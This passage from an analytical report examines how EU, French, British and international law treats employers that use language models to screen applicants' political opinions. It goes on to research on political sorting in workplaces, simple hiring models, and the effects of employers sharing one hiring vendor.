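EU equality law protects political opinions much less than EU data law does. A directive from 2000 bans discrimination at work based on religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that "belief" in the directive doesn't include political or trade union beliefs. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights does ban discrimination based on political opinion, but it generally doesn't bind private employers. It binds EU institutions, and national governments when they apply EU law.

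Member states can go further, as France does in its Labour Code, which forbids employers to exclude anyone from recruitment, or to punish or dismiss them, because of their political opinions. Under another article, employers can ask applicants only for information that helps to assess their ability to do the job. An applicant who sues must present facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer must then prove that it had an objective reason for its decision. Discrimination is also a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison and a €45,000 fine for an individual.

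Nolan would therefore have two claims against a Paris company, one over the search and one over the rejection. In a member state with no such law, she might have only the claim over the search.

### Britain

Britain kept the GDPR's rules on political opinions after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026, employers can let software make significant decisions alone in more cases, such as when it ranks applicants by exam results. They must tell the person about the decision and let them challenge it and ask for a human to step in. Parliament kept tight limits on decisions based even partly on sensitive data, such as political opinions, so the change does not help employers that rank applicants by their politics.

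The Equality Act 2010, which covers England, Wales and Scotland, protects religion and philosophical belief. It doesn't mention politics, but some political beliefs qualify as philosophical ones. In 2009 an appeal tribunal ruled that Tim Nicholson's belief in the moral urgency of climate change could be protected. To qualify, a belief must be genuine, serious and coherent, concern a weighty part of human life, be more than an opinion based on current information, and be worthy of respect in a democratic society. The judge suggested that belief in socialism or free-market capitalism might pass this test, but that support for a party would not.

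This distinction is hard to apply to vetting. An applicant may have a claim if a company rejects them as a convinced socialist, but probably doesn't if it rejects them as a Labour voter, even if the posts are the same. Employers also can't easily separate a protected belief from what someone posts about it. Kristie Higgs lost her job at a school after sharing Facebook posts critical of teaching about gender and same-sex relationships. In 2025 the Court of Appeal ruled that her dismissal was unlawful discrimination because it was a disproportionate response to the posts' wording.

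Northern Ireland has banned political discrimination at work since 1976, because of its history of conflict between Protestant unionists and Catholic nationalists. Its courts have interpreted "political opinion" to include ordinary disagreements between left and right. If a firm rejected an accountant for voting Conservative, the accountant could therefore sue in Northern Ireland but probably not in England.

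Employees in the rest of the UK gained some protection through *Redfearn v. United Kingdom* (2012). Arthur Redfearn drove a bus for disabled passengers in Bradford, most of whom were of Asian origin. Nobody had complained about his work, and his Asian supervisor had nominated him for an award. In 2004 his employer dismissed him after he won a council seat for the far-right British National Party, which then admitted only white members. He hadn't worked there long enough to claim unfair dismissal.

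The European Court of Human Rights ruled, by four votes to three, that Britain had violated a dismissed worker's freedom of association by giving him no way to challenge his dismissal. Since 2013 employees have been able to bring an unfair dismissal claim over their political opinions or affiliation from their first day, while most other unfair dismissal claims still require two years' service. The employer can still win by showing that it acted reasonably, for example because the employee's politics had seriously disrupted the work. The change doesn't help applicants, because it covers only dismissals.

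### The blacklisting regulations

The British regulations of 2010, which followed the exposure of the Consulting Association, protect applicants. They forbid anyone to compile, use, sell or supply a list of union members or activists that is meant to help employers discriminate. A person who loses a job because of such a list can claim compensation of at least £5,000.

The regulations cover only trade union membership and activities. Selling a list of bricklayers who had led strikes would break them, but selling a list of bricklayers who had joined the Green Party or organized tenants' rallies would not. Either sale would probably break data protection law.

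The blacklisting regulations may also fail to cover searches by language models. The Consulting Association needed an index because it couldn't research each applicant from scratch. A model can search for an applicant's union activity when the application arrives and keep nothing afterwards, and a single search may not amount to a "list". Rejecting someone for belonging to a union is illegal under a separate law whether or not a list exists, but a list is much easier to find and prove than the reason for a rejection. The Employment Rights Act 2025 lets ministers extend the regulations to more kinds of list, but that wouldn't necessarily cover a search that produces no list.

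### Convention 111

The main treaty on job discrimination from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, is Convention 111 of 1958. Countries that ratify it commit to a national policy of eliminating discrimination based on political opinion and six other grounds, including race, sex and religion. The Convention allows distinctions based on the real requirements of a job. It also allows measures against people justifiably suspected of endangering state security, as long as those people can appeal.

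About 175 countries have ratified the Convention, including Britain and every EU member state. The United States hasn't ratified it. President Bill Clinton sent it to the Senate in 1998, but the Senate has never approved it.

Ratification alone wouldn't have given Nolan a claim in Texas, because the Convention relies on governments to pass and enforce their own laws. China ratified it in 2006, and ten years later Pan and Zhang found Chinese employers penalizing applicants who supported Western democracy. The ILO can investigate and criticize a government, but it can't fine an employer. In 1987, for example, an ILO inquiry found that West Germany's loyalty checks went too far.

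### Enforcement so far

Regulators have punished employers for keeping sensitive records on staff, but few of the known cases involve party politics. In February 2026 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, inspected an Amazon warehouse at Passo Corese, near Rome, after press reports about the company's handling of workers' data. Managers had been interviewing workers who returned from an absence and recording details such as illnesses and participation in strikes, according to LaPresse's *Privacy regulator asks Amazon to stop profiling workers* (2026). The Garante ordered Amazon to stop using the data, which covered more than 1,800 workers. Amazon had kept records for up to ten years after workers left, and many managers could see them, according to IDPC's *Italy's Data Protection Authority orders Amazon to stop record-keeping* (2026), a summary by Malta's regulator.

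A French case is closer to political vetting. In 2023 the French regulator fined SAF Logistics, an air freight company with a Chinese parent, €200,000. The company had used a form to ask employees applying for posts at the parent company about their political affiliation, blood type and ethnicity, so it did not have to infer any of these. The law firm CMS compares this with a €215,000 fine in Berlin for a company that had recorded, among other things, which employees were interested in forming a works council.

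The closest case on inferring people's politics from their posts involved a research group, not an employer. Belgium's regulator fined the group, EU DisinfoLab, and fined one of its researchers €1,200, over an analysis of 55,000 Twitter accounts discussing a French political scandal. They had classified more than 3,300 of the accounts by politics and published the raw data without removing the identities. The regulator noted that this could expose people to discrimination, according to Conformally, which reposts entries from a database of fines.

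No European regulator appears to have penalized an employer for using AI to infer applicants' politics. This is weak evidence that employers don't do it, because regulators mostly learn of such things from complaints, leaks and the press. Suppose 200 employers vetted applicants in this way, and each had a one in 1,000 chance of exposure each year. The chance that none would come to light in five years is

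0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The lack of cases is stronger evidence against large, permanent files. Many managers could open Amazon's records, so many people could have told a journalist about them. If several big European employers kept political files on that scale, at least one employer's files would probably have leaked by now.

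## Whether automated vetting would sort workplaces by politics

If many employers used language models to learn applicants' politics and acted on it, people might end up working mostly with others who vote the same way. How much this would change working life depends on how sorted by politics workplaces already are and how much of that sorting employers cause.

### How divided American workplaces are

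Justin Frake, Reuben Hurst and Max Kagan matched public voter registrations to online employment profiles for more than 45 million American workers. The average Democrat's coworkers were 11.7 percentage points more Democratic than the average Republican's, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Democrats are more politically segregated than are Republicans* (2026). A gap of 100 points would mean that Democrats and Republicans never work together.

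Much of the gap comes from where people live and the work they do. Michigan Ross' *Check politics at the door?* reports that about two-thirds of coworkers in coal mining are Republican, compared with about a quarter in museums. When Frake, Hurst and Kagan accounted for place, industry and occupation, the gap fell to 2.9 points, about the same as the equivalent gap between men and women.

Most partisans still have many colleagues from the other party. The average Republican's coworkers are 50% Democratic, and the average Democrat's are 32% Republican. The overall gap hardly changed, from 11.1 points in 2012 to 11.0 in 2024. It was larger among both political donors and senior executives, at nearly 15 points.

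Chinoy and Koenen (2024), in *Political Sorting in the U.S. Labor Market*, used a different measure on 34.5 million LinkedIn profiles, also matched to voter files. They found that a partisan's coworker was 10% more likely to share their party than a random person from the same local labour market. If 40% of local people belonged to a worker's party, about 44% of that worker's coworkers would. The figure fell to 3.7% after they accounted for the coworkers' age, sex, race, education, occupation, industry and neighbourhood. Before these adjustments, workplaces were more divided by party than by race (7.6%) but less than by gender (15.1%).

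Both teams linked names to voter records much as an employer would. Chinoy and Koenen matched 40% of LinkedIn profiles to exactly one voter, mainly by name, location and approximate year of birth. Some of those matches must be wrong, and a wrong match gives a worker a stranger's party. These errors make workplaces look more politically mixed than they are, so the real division between workplaces is probably somewhat larger than measured.

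### Workers' choices and employers' choices

Employers' preferences are only one possible cause of the remaining 2.9 points. People may also choose jobs that suit their politics, hear about vacancies from like-minded friends, or adopt their colleagues' politics.

To measure the influence of colleagues, Chinoy and Koenen followed about 1.1 million people who changed jobs once. They compared people who had already moved with people who would make a similar move later. For someone who belonged to neither party, moving from a workplace with no Republicans to one with only Republicans raised the chance of registering as a Republican by five percentage points. People who already had a party hardly changed. The researchers attribute about 20% of the link between workers' and coworkers' politics to influence and the rest to who ends up working where.

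The researchers then tested how much salary workers would give up for an employer that shared their politics. They showed 975 people pairs of invented job advertisements with different salaries. Some of the advertisements emphasized liberal values such as equity or sustainability. The median Democrat would give up 2.9% of their salary for the liberal version, and the median Republican would give up 2.4% to avoid it. In a second survey, of 574 people, Democrats would give up 10% to avoid a company that donated to Republicans, and Republicans would give up 7.6% to avoid one that donated to Democrats.

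Chinoy and Koenen put the results of the first survey into a simple model of the labour market in which employers didn't discriminate. The model produced about as much segregation as they had observed, so workers' choices could explain the whole pattern. But the surveys used hypothetical jobs, and the result doesn't rule out discrimination by employers. Chinoy and Koenen leave open whether American employers would pay more to hire someone from their own party.

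Accounting for industry and place can also hide discrimination. If every mining company in a county turned Democrats away, comparing miners only with other miners in that county would not detect it. Discrimination by employers could therefore account for more than the 2.9 points that remain.

### What Brazilian owners do

Evidence about employers is much better in Brazil, where researchers could see the owner's party as well as the worker's. In *Politics At Work*, Colonnelli, Pinho Neto and Teso (2022) linked party membership records to data on the country's entire formal private sector from 2002 to 2019. About 11% of owners and 8% of workers belonged to a party. Depending on the year, workers who belonged to a party were 48% to 72% more likely to work for an owner from the same party than for one from another. The comparison was within the same town and industry and accounted for whether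 the worker and owner shared a sex, race, age and education level.

These percentages amount to small differences in a typical workplace. Suppose a party's members make up 2% of staff at firms whose owners belong to other parties. If their share is 60% higher at a firm whose owner belongs to their party, it would be 3.2%, or about one more member per 100 employees.

Some of this matching happens because owners hire through friends. The matching was stronger in small firms and in senior jobs, where personal connections matter more. But it was also strong among workers who came from far away. And when an owner switched parties, though their school friends presumably stayed the same, the firm soon hired more people from the new party and fewer from the old one.

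Owners also paid their existing staff differently depending on party. Managers from the owner's party earned 3.8% more than managers with no party, and blue-collar workers from the owner's party earned 1.5% more than blue-collar workers with no party. Members of other parties earned less than people with no party. In a survey of 891 owners, 29% admitted considering applicants' politics when hiring.

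Colonnelli and colleagues also asked 150 owners to rate invented résumés. The owners had a reason to answer honestly, because their ratings determined which real jobseekers' résumés they would later receive. They rated applicants from their own party higher than those from opposing parties.

This sorting happened without language models. The median firm in the Brazilian data had three workers and one owner, who could probably find out an applicant's politics by asking around. A recruiter at a company with 20,000 staff usually can't, but automated vetting might give large companies the kind of knowledge that small ones already have.

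### Intent and accuracy in a simple model

Suppose half of all applicants support party A, half support party B, and the two groups are equally able. An employer can't see anyone's politics but has a tool that labels each applicant A or B. The employer mildly prefers A and hires 1.5 people labelled A for every one labelled B, so 60% of its hires carry the A label. That preference is slightly stronger than the one Gift and Gift found in Republican Collin County, where majority-party applicants received 1.4 callbacks for every one that minority-party applicants received.

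If the labels are right with probability a, whichever party someone supports, the share of new staff who really support A is

0.6a + 0.4(1 − a)

The first term counts A supporters the tool labelled correctly, and the second counts those it mistook for B supporters. The table also includes an employer that hires only people labelled A.

| How often the labels are right | True share of A with a mild preference | True share of A if only people labelled A are hired |
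|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 54% | 70% |
| 80% | 56% | 80% |
| 100% | 60% | 100% |

When labels are right 80% of the time, the strength of the employer's preference affects hiring far more than further improvements to the tool would. Perfect labels would raise a mildly biased employer's share of hires from its preferred side only from 56% to 60%, while switching to a strict preference without improving the labels would raise it to 80%. An employer with no preference hires equal numbers from both sides however accurate the tool is.

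The results can also be compared with the measured gap between Democrats' and Republicans' coworkers. Suppose every employer has a mild preference, half of them for A and half for B, and the labels are right 80% of the time. Then 56% of A supporters work at firms that are 56% A, and the other 44% work at firms that are 44% A. The average A supporter's coworkers are

0.56 × 0.56 + 0.44 × 0.44 ≈ 50.7%

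The average A supporter's coworkers are about 50.7% A supporters, and the average B supporter's are 49.3%, a gap of about 1.4 points. If every employer were strict, the gap would be 36 points. If only one employer in ten were strict and the rest ignored politics, it would be 3.6 points, which is more than the 2.9 that now remain after accounting for place, industry and occupation.

A few determined employers could therefore divide workplaces more than a mild bias shared by all employers would. Employers' preferences may well be this uneven. In Abel and colleagues' experiment, the participants who paid the most attention to politics imposed a much larger penalty than the rest.

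The model leaves out several things that could change the result. Many applicants support neither party, and a tool may recognize one side's supporters more accurately than the other's. It also covers only hiring, but Brazilian workers were less likely to leave a firm if they shared the owner's party. Finally, the model assumes the same people apply everywhere. A company that hired a few more A supporters might attract more of them, since many workers will give up some pay for a congenial workplace, and a small bias could grow into a larger division over the years.

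### When many employers share one tool

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many employers rely on the same or similar software. In the model, sharing a tool doesn't change how politically divided workplaces are on average. Ten mildly biased employers would each hire 56% A supporters whether they shared one tool or each used a different one, as long as the labels were equally accurate. But sharing does affect individuals, because an applicant mislabelled by the tool is mislabelled at every employer that uses it.

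The best evidence on this comes from a hiring tool unrelated to politics. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking, and pymetrics recommended some of the applicants to the employer. It kept each person's results and reused them in other applications for up to 330 days.

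Pymetrics declined to recommend about 42% of applications. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendations, and among those who applied for ten, 4% got none. If each application had independently had a 42% chance of getting no recommendation, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. This comparison is rough because rates varied by position, but a more careful one by the researchers also found significantly more people with no recommendations than chance would produce.

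They contrast this with the large audit of US companies mentioned earlier, where the number of applicants ignored by every company was close to what would be expected by chance. Most of those companies probably didn't share a vendor. The contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because the auditors made their applicants about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability and some would do badly with almost any recruiter. Part of the 4% may therefore be unrelated to sharing a vendor.

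Bommasani and colleagues also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them, partly because pymetrics built separate models for different employers. But a shared vendor still made it harder to avoid being rejected everywhere. In a more realistic simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring their risk of total rejection below one in 1,000, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

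Pymetrics trained each of its hiring models to recognize people who resembled a sample of at least 50 of the employer's current staff in the same role. If a vendor did this with applicants' social media posts, a company whose staff were mostly Democrats could end up with a model that favoured Democrats, even if nobody had asked for one. No one has reported a tool that works this way, but such a tool could help perpetuate the existing political division between workplaces.

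According to Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, 90% of US employers already use AI tools to sort and rank applicants, and most of them rely on the same few vendors. No comparable figures exist for political screening.

### Exclusion from jobs and division between workplaces

Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that people worry too much about monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that with a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number of people end up without a job whether or not employers share an algorithm. Suppose three people apply for one job at each of two firms, and the firms rank them at random. Each person has a one in three chance of missing out, whether the firms share a ranking or each make their own.

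They allow for an exception that matters for political vetting. If every available algorithm is extremely biased against one group or another, employers who all use the same algorithm will rank an entire group last. If employers use different algorithms, members of every group might still find work.

Even then, their argument about the number of jobs holds, but workplaces could become deeply divided by party. Suppose 50 A supporters and 50 B supporters apply to nine companies, which hire ten people each, one company after another. All nine share a ranking that puts every A supporter above every B supporter. The first five companies hire all 50 A supporters, and the last four hire 40 B supporters. Ten people would miss out under any ranking, but here all ten support B. No company has staff from both parties, and the companies that hire first, probably the most attractive ones, have only A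 supporters.

If instead half of employers wanted A supporters and half wanted B supporters, both groups could find equally many jobs, but at different companies. The two biases would cancel out in the employment figures but make workplaces more politically divided.

If some employers screened out Democrats and others screened out Republicans, the effects on job opportunities might not cancel out. Most American companies have more Democrats than Republicans on staff, but their senior leaders are more Republican, as Hurst notes in *Smith's Reuben Hurst and Co-Authors Map Political Fault Lines* (University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, 2026). Which party's supporters lost more jobs would depend on whether executives or recruiters did the vetting. In a town where nearly all employers support one party, someone from the other party would have to move or commute.

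Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and correct, because one audit covers every employer that uses it. This would help only if the vendor gave auditors access. If individual managers asked chatbots about applicants instead, auditors would have no single system to examine.

### What might hold sorting back

An employer that turns away able people because of their politics should lose out to rivals that hire them. The Brazilian results partly support this. Workers from the owner's party had less education than their colleagues, especially in management, and firms with more of these workers grew more slowly than similar firms. But the slow growth may have other causes, such as an owner who prefers to hire friends rather than look for the best person.

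Competition did not end the practice in Brazil either. Within the same town, owners employed workers from their own party 41% more often than chance would predict in 2002–2006, and 67% more often in 2016–2019. An owner can choose to accept a slightly lower profit, much as someone might pay more for a pleasant office.

Employers with many applicants also lose less by screening for politics. If ability follows a bell curve and the employer can tell who is best, the best of 100 applicants is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the employer considers only half of them, the best is about 2.25 above. Cutting a pool of four applicants to two lowers the average ability of the best one by nearly twice as much. Companies are now getting almost three times as many applications for entry-level jobs as in 2022, according to Stanford HAI, so they lose less by being selective, whether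 for good or bad reasons.

Some employers may even expect to benefit from political uniformity. Hurst warns that managers might be tempted to build politically uniform workplaces to avoid conflict between colleagues. Staff could encourage this too. *Political Identities and the Politics of Workplace Cooperation* reports a British survey experiment in which workers avoided close collaboration with supporters of other parties.

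Applicants can also protect themselves by deleting posts or never writing about politics. Suppose half of them leave nothing for the tool to read, and the mildly biased employer treats them neutrally. If the tool labels the rest correctly 80% of the time, the share of A supporters among the employer's new staff falls from 56% to 53%. But this protection fails if the employer distrusts people with no online presence or can look up their party registration or donations. People who keep quiet to protect their careers also give up part of public life.

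The strongest reason for doubt is that nobody has shown that mass political vetting is happening. Employers could already search voter files and social media before 2024, yet the political gap between workplaces barely changed. However, that period ended just as language models were becoming cheap enough to use for reading everyone's posts. The estimates for 2012 and 2024 are each uncertain by about a point either way, so a mild bias at every employer, which would add about 1.4 points in the model, might have been hard to notice.

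### What early sorting would look like

If sorting began, it would appear first among new hires, because most of a company's staff stay from one year to the next. Suppose a company is evenly split and replaces a fifth of its staff each year, and 56% of its new hires support A. Supporters of A would make up only 51.2% of its workforce after one year and 54% after five. Someone looking only at new hires would see the full six-point shift in the first year.

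An increase in political sorting among new hires wouldn't be enough to show that AI was the cause, since it may have started earlier. An earlier version of Kagan's work with Frake and Hurst, in *Walking the Tightrope* (Kagan 2024), reported that sorting among people joining firms had increased since 2017, several years before language models came into wide use. The later study describes only a slight tendency for new hires to join firms where more colleagues share their politics. Researchers would need to look for a break in the existing sorting trend.

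Researchers could test whether automated vetting sorts workplaces by politics by comparing companies that start using social media screening with similar ones that don't, before and after the change. They could now measure the politics of each company's staff with *VRscores*, a data set built from voter registrations. It covers far more employees and organizations than older measures based on donations, and gives a different party leaning for one in five organizations. It would be harder to find out which companies had bought screening, and when.

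To separate employers' decisions from workers' choices, researchers would also need to know who applied. If a company's applicants and hires both became more Republican by the same amount, the likely explanation would be that different people wanted to work there. A change in hires without a change in applicants would more likely reflect the company's decisions. Voter files don't record rejected applications, so this evidence would have to come from employers or their software vendors.

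Two further patterns would be evidence of automated screening in particular. The change should be larger among applicants with public accounts than among equally qualified people from the same party without them. If employers shared a screening firm, applicants rejected by one of its clients should be rejected more often by its other clients than by employers that don't use the firm.

Workers who feared vetting might try to protect themselves by no longer registering with a party. Voter files would then not show their affiliation, so workplaces could become more divided without much change in the gap measured by studies that rely on those files.
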